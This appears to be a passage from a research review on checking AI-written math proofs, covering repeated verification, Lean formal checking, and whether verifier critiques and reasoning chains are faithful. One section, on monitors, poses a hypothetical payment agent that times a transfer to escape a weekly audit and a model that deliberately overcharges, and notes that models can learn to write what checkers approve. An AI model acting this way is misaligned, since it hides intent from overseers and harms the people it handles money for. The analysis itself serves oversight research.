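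When the system didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the genuine flaws in its own proof, so a mathematician could tell which proofs to distrust and where to start reading.

### When every check must accept

Stopping only when all 64 checks pass is an extreme form of pessimistic verification, in which a verifier checks a proof several times and rejects it if any one check fails. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and reports that majority voting hardly helped in its tests. If only two of eight checks notice a subtle gap, a majority vote still accepts the proof.

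The paper's most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error, so three rounds take at most seven checks. In a test with GPT-5-mini on 300 Olympiad-level proofs, the share of flawed proofs rejected rose from about 68% with a single check to 84% with this version, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

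The loss on correct proofs follows from the arithmetic. If each check accepts a proof with probability p, independently of the others, all N checks accept it with probability pᴺ:

| One check accepts | All 8 accept | All 64 accept |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 95% | 66% | 4% |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% | practically never |

The rule is very good at catching flaws that the verifier finds in half its checks. But a verifier with a 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof in each check will reject 96% of correct proofs over 64 checks. A search can tolerate some of these rejections because it has hundreds of proofs to choose from, but someone with one proof to check can't. Invented flaws therefore do much more harm under this rule than in a single check, which is another reason for meta-verification.

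Huang and colleagues also examined cases where a verifier had rejected a proof that human graders had marked correct. In 9 of 20 rejections by GPT-5, the verifier had found a critical error that the graders had missed. Another 9 were for minor errors, and only 2 were baseless. Of 20 rejections by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 were baseless. GPT-5's critiques helped the researchers correct the human labels, which would have been harder if the verifier had answered only "No".

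### AdvancedMathBench

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined pessimistic verification with a reward for accurate critiques. Its test material, from July 2026, includes 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics. Experts analysed each proof in full and distinguished fatal errors from easily repairable ones. If they had marked only the first error, as in ProcessBench, they could have recorded a slip in notation and missed a later error that invalidates the proof.

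Unlike DeepSeek's, their meta-verifier compares a critique with an expert's analysis of the same proof and rewards agreement on the verdict, the location of the errors and the reasons. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b can do this without special training, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. When the same model had to verify proofs without the expert's analysis, it rejected only 39% of the invalid ones. Comparing two critiques is evidently much easier than writing a good one, but this method needs an expert analysis of every proof used in training.

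Kong and colleagues report a score they call Rough F1, the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected. It is "rough" because it depends only on the verdict, so a verifier that rejects an invalid proof for a bad reason gets full credit. The table shows how their verifier, built on a 35-billion-parameter model, scored on 94 proofs held back from training as they made successive changes to it.

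| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Rough F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, prompted | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| Base model, prompted | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained, reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Trained, reward from the meta-verifier | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With more expert-labelled proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
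| With eight passes that must all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

The final verifier beats GPT-5.5 by 11.5 points when it checks each proof eight times, and by 8.5 points when it checks each proof once. The lead could be smaller on unfamiliar problems, because the training data may have included other proofs of the test problems. The expert-labelled set contained mostly flawed proofs, which had made the verifier too quick to reject. The team had models correct some of these proofs and added the results, about 1,200 proofs, as valid examples, which produced the largest gain.

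Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict added 2.6 points, which suggests that learning to give the right reasons can also improve verdicts, although a difference this small on 94 proofs could be chance. In DeepSeek's experiment, by contrast, better critiques left the accuracy of the scores unchanged.

The models that Kong and colleagues tested but did not train were much better at reaching correct verdicts than at justifying them. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs in the full set of 888, but only 55.1% with a critique that the meta-verifier judged accurate. In about a quarter of its correct rejections, it gave wrong or incomplete reasons.

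### When the checks share their mistakes

The last two rows of the table also test the assumption that the passes are independent. One pass accepts 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of invalid ones. If every pass made independent errors at these rates, all eight would accept

0.814⁸ = 19% of valid proofs, and 0.23⁸ = 0.0008% of invalid ones

The Rough F1 would be about 32, and the rule would be useless because it would reject nearly everything. In fact, all eight passes accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and 15.0% of the invalid ones. The verifier mostly gives the same verdict on a proof each time.

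This consistency means that repeated checks reject few valid proofs, but it also means that they keep accepting many invalid ones. Of the invalid proofs that pass one check, roughly two thirds pass eight. Suppose the verifier can't recognize the flaws in 15% of the invalid proofs, and each check has a 10% chance of missing the flaw in any of the others. One check then accepts 23.5% of the invalid proofs, and eight checks accept about 15%. Adding more checks won't lower that figure further, because they help only with errors that the verifier sometimes notices.

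The same limit applies to DeepSeek's search. Sixty-four acceptances from one model are weaker evidence than sixty-four independent acceptances would be, and a search that revises proofs until they pass will tend to keep errors that the verifier can't detect. To catch them, a developer needs a check that fails in different ways, such as another model, a person or a formal proof checker. The contest results are convincing because human experts graded the proofs afterwards.

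### What a formal checker guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A program called the kernel checks every inference in a proof written in a language such as Lean. If the kernel works correctly, it catches any error in the argument, however plausible it looks.

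Writing formal proofs used to be slow. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI systems made translation into Lean practical. As an example, Hales cites Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines and was produced in 11 days.

But the kernel checks a formal statement, which may not mean the same thing as the original text. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, although nobody could prove it. An unwanted extra assumption is more dangerous, because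 it can make a hard theorem easy, and Lean will then correctly certify a proof of the easy one.

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with students who didn't know Lean. Their system uses language models to translate the steps of a proof from ordinary language into Lean and look for a formal proof of each one. It then translates the formal statement back into English so the student can see what Lean checked. In 23 sessions, students in a university linear algebra course submitted 137 proofs, and experts examined every step.

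The system mistranslated 22 of the 117 incorrect steps (almost 19%), which are the ones a checker most needs to catch, but only 18 of the 1,038 correct ones (under 2%). Most often, the translating model had silently corrected the student's mistake. If a student left out a transpose and multiplied matrices whose sizes didn't fit, the statement wouldn't compile in Lean, so the model repaired it. Lean then accepted a step that the student hadn't written.

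Lean's guarantee largely held when the translation was faithful. The system passed an incorrect step only once, when it misclassified a claim as a known fact and never sent it to be proved. It more often rejected correct work, reporting an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs. This usually happened because the proving model couldn't find a formal proof of a step, which doesn't show that the step is false.

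Students could often detect a bad translation. Their judgement matched the experts' on 83% of the unfaithfully translated steps, and in 11 revisions, a silent correction helped them notice their own mistake. But in three cases they overlooked a mistranslation, usually because the system had marked the step with a green light and they were focusing on the steps with error messages.

Formal checking was weaker at explaining errors. Experts judged that 63% of the messages about individual steps described the mistake understandably. Lean's errors often concerned small technical details, while students needed to know what was wrong with their idea. In one example, ChatGPT identified the problem at a more useful level. A written critique can explain a flaw in the reader's own terms, but it may get the logic wrong. Lean checks logic reliably, though it may check a slightly different claim from the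 one intended or explain the result badly.

The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that students did better with LeanSide than with an ordinary chatbot. It does suggest that people come to trust a formal check by comparing it with their own reasoning. Students' confidence rose after they had compared each translated step with what they had meant, though it had risen little when the system first marked a proof correct.

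### How people check the strongest models' proofs

The most important AI proofs of 2026 rely more on formal checking than on written critiques. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts of results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. The error broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean version.

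Lean code attached to a paper doesn't necessarily prove the paper's main claim. According to Xena, the files for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code don't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never said that they did. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary.

Even checking the statement can take a lot of work. Another company, Axiom, produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

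Some developers give this task to models. Anthropic's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. According to the company's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. Models also compared it with the printed version. Lean checked the derivation, so it would have caught any mistake the copies shared there. They could still have shared a mistake when comparing the two versions, because that comparison was an ordinary written check outside Lean.

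Outside auditors can examine the formal statement instead. In December 2026, Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, which constructs an operator on a Hilbert space with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Mathematicians already had such examples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so if the Lean statement was loosely worded, the proof could have established only a long-known result. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) expanded the definitions in the statement and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. The auditors also rebuilt the proof from the published code and ran it through three proof checkers.

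The proof of the Riemann hypothesis received the most thorough check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in any one of them, such as the one discovered in Lean's kernel earlier in 2026.

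These checks leave almost no doubt that the theorem is true, but they don't explain why. Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of a different proof, written by a person in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean could not check it without a translation, but readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

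## Whether the critique explains the verdict

A generative step verifier's verdict comes from a neural network, and the critique may not show how the network reached it. By contrast, when Lean accepts a proof, the reason is clear because its kernel applies fixed rules that anyone can read. Researchers use "faithful" for at least three properties of written reasoning, and each matters to a reader for a different reason.

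Even when the verdict is right, the critique can name a flaw that doesn't exist, and the reader then looks for the problem in the wrong place.

A critique can cause the verdict or merely accompany it. If it causes the verdict, it shows how the verifier will probably treat similar steps, and correcting a mistake in the critique should correct the verdict. If it doesn't, it may not be a reliable guide to how the verifier treats similar steps, and correcting it may leave the verdict unchanged.

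The reasoning chain that the verifier checks may not show how the solver, the model that wrote it, reached its answer. *SIFT* (2026) defines a chain as faithful if the computation it describes produces the answer. In an unfaithful chain, the answer depends on something the text leaves out. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers test for it indirectly. The verifier checks only the written chain, so a reader who assumes the chain is faithful may wrongly believe that the verifier has also checked how the solver reached its answer.

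### A right verdict for a wrong reason

Suppose a jacket costs $80, the shop takes 25% off, and the buyer pays 10% tax on the sale price. A solution calculates a discount of $20 (step 1), a sale price of $60 (step 2), a tax of $8 because 10% of $80 is $8 (step 3), and a total of $68 (step 4). The tax should be $6, so step 3 is wrong. A verifier might check that step in any of these ways:

| Critique of step 3 | Is it true? | Verdict | Reward for the verdict |
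|---|---|---|---|
| The tax applies to the $60 sale price, not to $80. | Yes | Incorrect | 1 |
| 10% of $80 is $9, not $8. | No | Incorrect | 1 |
| 10% of $80 is $8, as the step says. | Yes | Correct | 0 |

Xiong and colleagues trained their judges with this kind of reward, which would reinforce the false reason about $9 as strongly as the true one. The false critique could also pass the filters that Khalifa and colleagues and *ScalePRM* used to select checks for a model to imitate, because neither filter tested the reasons.

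Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, express the problem as a formula. In simplified form, with c for the critique, a verifier's expected reward is

Σ p(c) · p(right verdict | c) = p(right verdict)

where the sum runs over all the critiques it might write. The critiques drop out of the result. Two verifiers that are right 80% of the time earn the same reward, even if one writes sound critiques and the other writes false ones.

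Training on verdicts can still improve critiques when careful critiques lead to correct verdicts more often, which is the idea behind TIPS. But it improves critiques only to the extent that this makes verdicts more accurate. DeepSeek's meta-verification rewards true critiques directly. Neither method tests whether the stated reason produced the verdict.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a right verdict comes with a wrong reason, in judges that choose the better of two chatbot responses rather than in step verifiers. Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference explanation for each choice, then decided whether the judge's explanation agreed with it. On one set of comparisons, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate, choosing the better response 74.7% and 74.1% of the time. But Gemini-3-Pro rejected the explanations for 59% of RRM-32B's right choices, compared with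 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

Training Qwen3-14B only on verdicts raised its accuracy slightly, to 75.5%, but raised its share of wrong reasons to 46.9%. A reward that also required the right reason cut that share to 29.2% and gave the highest accuracy, 76.3%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, verdict-only training had small, mixed effects on the reasons.

These figures probably overstate the problem, since an explanation can differ from Gemini's and still be valid. The stronger models of the time also did much better. GPT-5 in reasoning mode gave a wrong reason for about 12% of its correct choices.

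*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons written by people instead. In one example, a user asks for adverts for Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose the response that people preferred. o3's critique points out that the other response exceeds the limit and omits the name. o3-mini's critique praises the chosen response's emoji and the heading that labels its adverts as under 100 characters, but doesn't include a character count. o3 gives three of the four reasons that the human expert listed, and o3-mini gives none.

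Wang and colleagues then trained a judge with rewards only for its verdicts. Its verdicts improved about as fast as those of a judge also rewarded for its reasons, but the share of human reasons it recovered fell from 25% to 21%, while the other judge recovered 37%. The reward didn't require the verdict-only judge to check the evidence, and it increasingly praised the winner without comparing it with the loser. This fault rose from 18% of its stated reasons to 62%.

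When Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons. The verdict therefore may not follow from the critique, even when the critique is good.

### Editing the reasons to see if the verdict moves

The most direct way to test whether a critique causes a verdict is to change only the critique. In the jacket example, a researcher could replace "the tax applies to the $60 sale price" with "the tax applies to $80" and see whether the verifier then accepts step 3.

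Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on twelve open models in *Breaking the Chain*. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in a rubric of true-or-false items, each worth some points, and then gives a grade. The researchers changed items in the rubric and asked for the grade again. The grade is the sum of the points, so there is only one correct grade after each edit.

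They compared how often the model's verdict matched its own unedited rubric with how often it matched the rubric both before and after they edited it. On three of their four tasks, the rate of matching both was lower by about 18 to 23 percentage points on average. The largest drop came from Qwen3-235B on a task that required it to trace a short program line by line and then state the program's output. Its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. If a model can work out the output directly from the program, it has little need to use the trace.

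An ignored edit has other possible explanations. The model may add up the points incorrectly, or it may reasonably discount the edited rubric because it contradicts the student's answer. When Somov and colleagues had a separate tool calculate the verdict from whatever rubric or trace the model passed to it, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. Much of the apparent unfaithfulness therefore came from trouble with the calculation, although the researchers think the stronger models were bypassing the program traces.

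They also found that models followed edits that introduced errors more reliably than edits that corrected them. This is the opposite of what a teacher needs when they fix a mistake in a rubric and expect the grade to change.

Judges sometimes disregard their own evidence even when nothing has been edited. In *Cherry-pick Override*, judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. For some claims, the right verdict was that the evidence conflicted. When one open-weight judge wrongly took a side on these claims, its list included evidence against that side in 27 of 58 cases. Another judge's list did so in 13 of 37 cases, and the remaining judges' lists did so more often.

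In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed irrelevant labels while keeping the evidence the same. Their judges compared two paraphrased summaries of the same document, one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software. The labels were swapped at first, and the researchers then revealed the correct ones. Judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time.

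Telling the judges to work through set criteria hardly helped. But when they had to write notes with quoted passages first, then score the summaries using only those notes, they changed their verdict just 5% to 22% of the time. This suggests that a developer can make the verdict depend more on the written evidence by settling that evidence before the judge scores. The study covered only the scoring of summaries, by five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

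Another test is to remove the explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons when they had to answer immediately. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved slightly. For step verifiers, GenPRM's gain from writing its analysis shows that the text affects the verdict, but not that the particular reason a reader sees was the one that mattered.

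### What hidden states can and can't confirm

If the wording is unreliable, a developer might look inside the model to see whether the right information lies behind it. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small language models to write an explanation followed by a short claim that a program can check. A simple classifier read the model's hidden states over the explanation and tried to predict the program's result. An added term in the training loss pushed the model to make that prediction possible:

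loss = L(text) + λ₁ L(claim) + λ₂ L(classifier)

In a test on computer code, the classifier recovered 98.6% of the results on average, compared with 28.6% without the added term. But the explanations were still wrong. Given selection sort, a method whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, a model made the correct claims about time and memory but described the code in prose as adding up a list in a single pass. In a rerun with GPT-2, the classifier was right every time, but the prose gave the correct running time in only about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

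Raising λ₂ from 1 to 10,000 made no difference. The classifier's loss shapes the hidden states, and only the loss on the text trains the model to choose particular words.

Ananthula and Kumarappan also tested cause and effect with activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. In an artificial task, they replaced the states over an explanation with those from a different example. The model's claim changed to match the new states in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model trained without the added term. So the states over an explanation can control a claim, but this experiment didn't test whether the words did.

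The evidence has serious limits. The models were no larger than GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and the patching and the faulty code explanations come from different experiments. The researchers also deliberately trained the code models on explanations that didn't match the code, which partly accounts for the faulty explanations. The experiment still shows that a classifier can find the right information behind a false explanation.

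Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found a similar gap between a judge's internal states and its verdict. On comparisons designed so that the worse answer looks better, 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time. Classifiers trained on the same judges' internal states agreed 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and other surface features. Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that this doesn't show that the judges used the information, and they didn't test written explanations.

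### When the cause doesn't matter

A critique can be useful even if it didn't influence the verdict. Suppose the verifier solved the jacket problem without writing out its work, got $66, rejected the solution because it ended at $68, and only then wrote an objection to step 3. The objection is still correct, and the reader can see that the solution took the tax on $80 instead of $60.

Checking a verdict by reading the critique works well for a local error, where the critique points to one line and gives a reason that the reader can test. Testing the reason takes less work than finding the error would have, and if the reason is false, the reader loses only a little time. Checking works less well when the critique claims that something is missing. The reader has to look through the rest of a proof to confirm that it never shows that a limit exists, for example.

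Checking the critique's statements can't confirm a verdict of "no fault found". A critique of the jacket solution might say that 25% of $80 is $20, $80 minus $20 is $60, 10% of $80 is $8, and $60 plus $8 is $68. Each statement is true, so checking them one by one won't reveal the error that the critique missed. To confirm there is no error, the reader would have to review the whole solution, which is the work the verifier was supposed to save. The best reason to trust the approval is the verifier's record on similar solutions with known errors, and that record would be just as informative without the critique.

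Sun and colleagues account for this by scoring an explanation on three criteria. Soundness is whether its statements are true and follow from one another, coverage is whether it addresses the issues that matter, and decision support is whether its valid statements justify the verdict. The jacket critique would score well on soundness and badly on coverage. To measure coverage, a separate model lists the important issues without seeing the explanation. If that list also omits the tax, missing it doesn't lower the critique's coverage score.

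When a model checks critiques for the reader, the result also depends on what the developer asks it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gave three judges explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings hardly distinguished explanations that would help the requester from those that wouldn't, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

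GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.67 when asked whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved. The equivalent question for a critique of a solution would be whether fixing the named line makes the solution correct, which is much more specific than whether the critique seems right.

### Whether the chain shows how the solver got its answer

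A verifier can judge every step of a reasoning chain correctly even when the solver didn't need that chain to reach its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how often the chain is unnecessary after training that rewards only final answers.

Their measure of causal importance cuts the chain off after each token and makes the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens and p_T is its probability after the whole chain of T tokens, then

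causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. If the model is already 95% sure of its answer before it starts writing and remains so, the score is close to 0. If its answer becomes likely only near the end of the chain, the score is high.

The other measure, sufficiency, assesses what another reader can learn from the chain. The researchers remove the final answer from the text and ask GPT-4o-mini to answer twice, once from the chain alone and once from the chain and the question together. The chain scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing.

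Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks, most of them outside mathematics. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests that the model's answer on those tasks was effectively fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

The researchers then trained the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, the average accuracy difference between training with and without reasoning was only 5 points. Where at least one measure had stayed high, training with reasoning led by 18 points. The chains were least informative on tasks where the model didn't need them, so they may be more informative on problems that a model can't solve without reasoning.

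The problem also seems fixable. On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to zero, the team first trained the model on 64 reasoning chains written by o3-mini, then trained it on answers as usual. Causal importance reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward generally improved both without reducing accuracy. These results come mainly from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

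A chain's correctness is only weakly related to its faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found a mutual information of 0.057 between the two, where 0 means they are independent. Even a chain that affects the answer may be incomplete. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a model may follow several internal routes to an answer but describe only one. Training pressure on visible reasoning can also make it less informative, because a model can learn to write what the checker approves of.

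### Correct steps and bad intentions

This matters little for a proof, because the theorem is true if every step is valid, even if the model guessed the result and wrote the proof afterwards. But someone who reads a chain of thought to find out what an AI system is trying to do needs the text to reflect what drives the system's behaviour.

A step verifier checks whether each step is correct, which doesn't reveal why the agent took it. Suppose an AI agent that manages payments writes that the audit runs every Monday, that today is Tuesday, and that a transfer made now will therefore go unnoticed for six days. Each statement may be true, and the conclusion follows, so the verifier should approve all three steps. A supervisor would still want to know why the agent was thinking about when the audit runs.

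An incorrect step doesn't reveal intent either. If a model deliberately takes the tax on $80 to overcharge a customer, the step looks the same as one made by mistake. The verifier can catch the error, which may prevent the harm, but it would label both steps "incorrect".

Step labels such as those in PRM800K record whether the reasoning is sound, so they don't teach a verifier to recognize concealment or a harmful goal. A developer who wants to detect either has to ask the monitor about it directly and test the monitor on cases where the intent is known. Such a monitor could also write critiques, but it would depend much more than a step verifier does on the chain of thought being faithful. If the payment agent thinks about the audit without writing it down, its chain of thought may contain only a correctly calculated transfer.

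## Limits set by the verifier's own errors

A critique can accurately explain its verdict and still be wrong. Verifiers are useful because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, but they can still make frequent mistakes. Wrong verdicts do more damage when correct solutions are rare, and even more when a model trains on those verdicts.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

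Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of generation-verification gap. The computational kind covers problems like sudoku, where a finished grid is quick to check even if it took a long time to fill in. The factual kind exists because recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. The aesthetic kind concerns taste, since many people can recognize great prose but can't write it. A proof in ordinary prose doesn't fit the sudoku pattern well, because there is no fixed rule for checking it. Noticing a missing case may take nearly as much insight as writing the proof.

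In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models check hard mathematics. They took 80 problems from recent olympiads, most of them open-ended, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough support or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this strict standard, 58% of the steps were right. Claude Sonnet 4 got over half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 complete solutions were right.

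The team tested 29 verifiers on these steps, some of them prompted judges and some step scorers. They report the ordinary and harmonic means of two rates, the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. Those means imply the following rates for five of the prompted judges:

| Judge | Right steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 79 |
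| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98 | 10 |

The weak judges fail by approving almost everything. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single value and then used it for all values. The human annotators caught this, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

GPT-5 was the best verifier, with a harmonic mean of 85.8, but it scored only 69.7 when it had to name the first wrong step. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen step scorer scored 37.3 on that task, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. These models date from 2025 and current ones should do better, but the drop shows that a verifier can do well on easier problems and still do poorly on harder ones.

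Pandit and colleagues also had the three solvers check their own solutions. On nearly every problem, a model labelled a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

However, a verifier in this comparison can outscore the solver by catching only a few errors, because one that approves every step already matches the solver's score. If 58% of steps were correct, a verifier with Claude Sonnet 4's rates from the table would label about 75% of steps correctly but still miss more than half of the errors. The result therefore shows that models can detect some of their own mistakes, but not that they detect most of them.

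Longer checks helped much more than repeated ones. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its harmonic mean from 59.7 to 70.9, while a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort checks barely changed it.

### Facts, and models from other families

To study the factual gap, Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, so that they controlled exactly what the models had read. They trained eight open models from four families on ten paraphrases of each fact. The models learned to recognize the facts before they could state them. When the models were then trained on unrelated material, their ability to state the facts declined faster than their ability to recognize them.

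After the team changed an answer in the training sentences, the models gave the new answer when asked for the fact. But as verifiers, they accepted the new answer and often the old one too. The training text contained no statement that the old answer was now false.

The gap also appears in larger models. GPT-5.4 could give the final score of NBA games from around 2013 only about half the time, but it accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected altered ones 88% of the time. More reasoning didn't close the gap, presumably because a model can't work out a score it doesn't remember.

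Models reject wrong answers less often when the answers are plausible. In a test on the Billboard Hot 100 music chart, models had to say whether a song held a certain position in a given week. They rejected a wrong song less often when it had held that position the week before or after than when it was picked at random from the top ten. A model's own wrong answers are likely to be plausible to it, so tests with artificial errors may overstate how well it checks itself.

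Using a different model to check can help. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tried a cheap version in which the second model reads an answer but writes nothing. They computed the answer's perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability that the second model gives to token t of an answer with T tokens. High perplexity means that the second model would have been unlikely to write that answer, which suggests an error. They measured the method by the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher perplexity than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

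On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, a model of the same size from another family could check as well as a much stronger model. Qwen-7B scored 0.90 when checking OLMo-7B and 0.84 when checking the far weaker Qwen-0.5B. Across all pairs, the accuracy gap between the two models had no clear relation to how well the check worked. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models from different families make different confident mistakes, which would make their disagreement informative.

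On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, a stronger checker did help. Scores averaged 0.78 for pairs of models with a large difference in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, the score was 0.42, worse than guessing. A checker can't spot a wrong answer if it and the answering model both lack the relevant knowledge. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and wrote no critiques, so the results apply only indirectly to generative step verifiers.

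Stronger models from different companies share mistakes too. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about closing values of the S&P 500 share index. Both were more than 90% accurate, but they were wrong on the same questions over twice as often as expected by chance.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges miss the same errors, just as a vote among one model's checks reinforces the mistakes that model makes consistently.

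### The arithmetic of false acceptance

Suppose a share p of the solutions to a problem is right. If a verifier accepts right solutions at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the share of accepted solutions that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 sounds reliable, but the result depends heavily on p:

| Solutions that are right | Accepted solutions that are right |
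|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |

If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 1,000 sampled solutions will include about 100 right ones and 900 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones will accept about 90 of each. With 10,000 samples, it will accept about 900 of each. More sampling makes it more likely that at least one accepted solution is right, but about half of the accepted solutions are still wrong.

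The rate of false acceptance matters much more here than the rate of false rejection. If the verifier accepted every correct solution, the share of accepted solutions that are correct would rise only from 50% to 53%. If it instead accepted 1% of wrong solutions rather than 10%, the share would rise to 91%. Requiring a second verifier with the same error rates to accept as well would raise the share to 90%, but only if the two verifiers' errors were independent.

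Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that if a developer keeps sampling until a solution passes an imperfect check, accuracy has a ceiling that no amount of compute can raise. They tested this on programming problems whose unit tests, short programs that check for expected outputs, didn't cover every case. A weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

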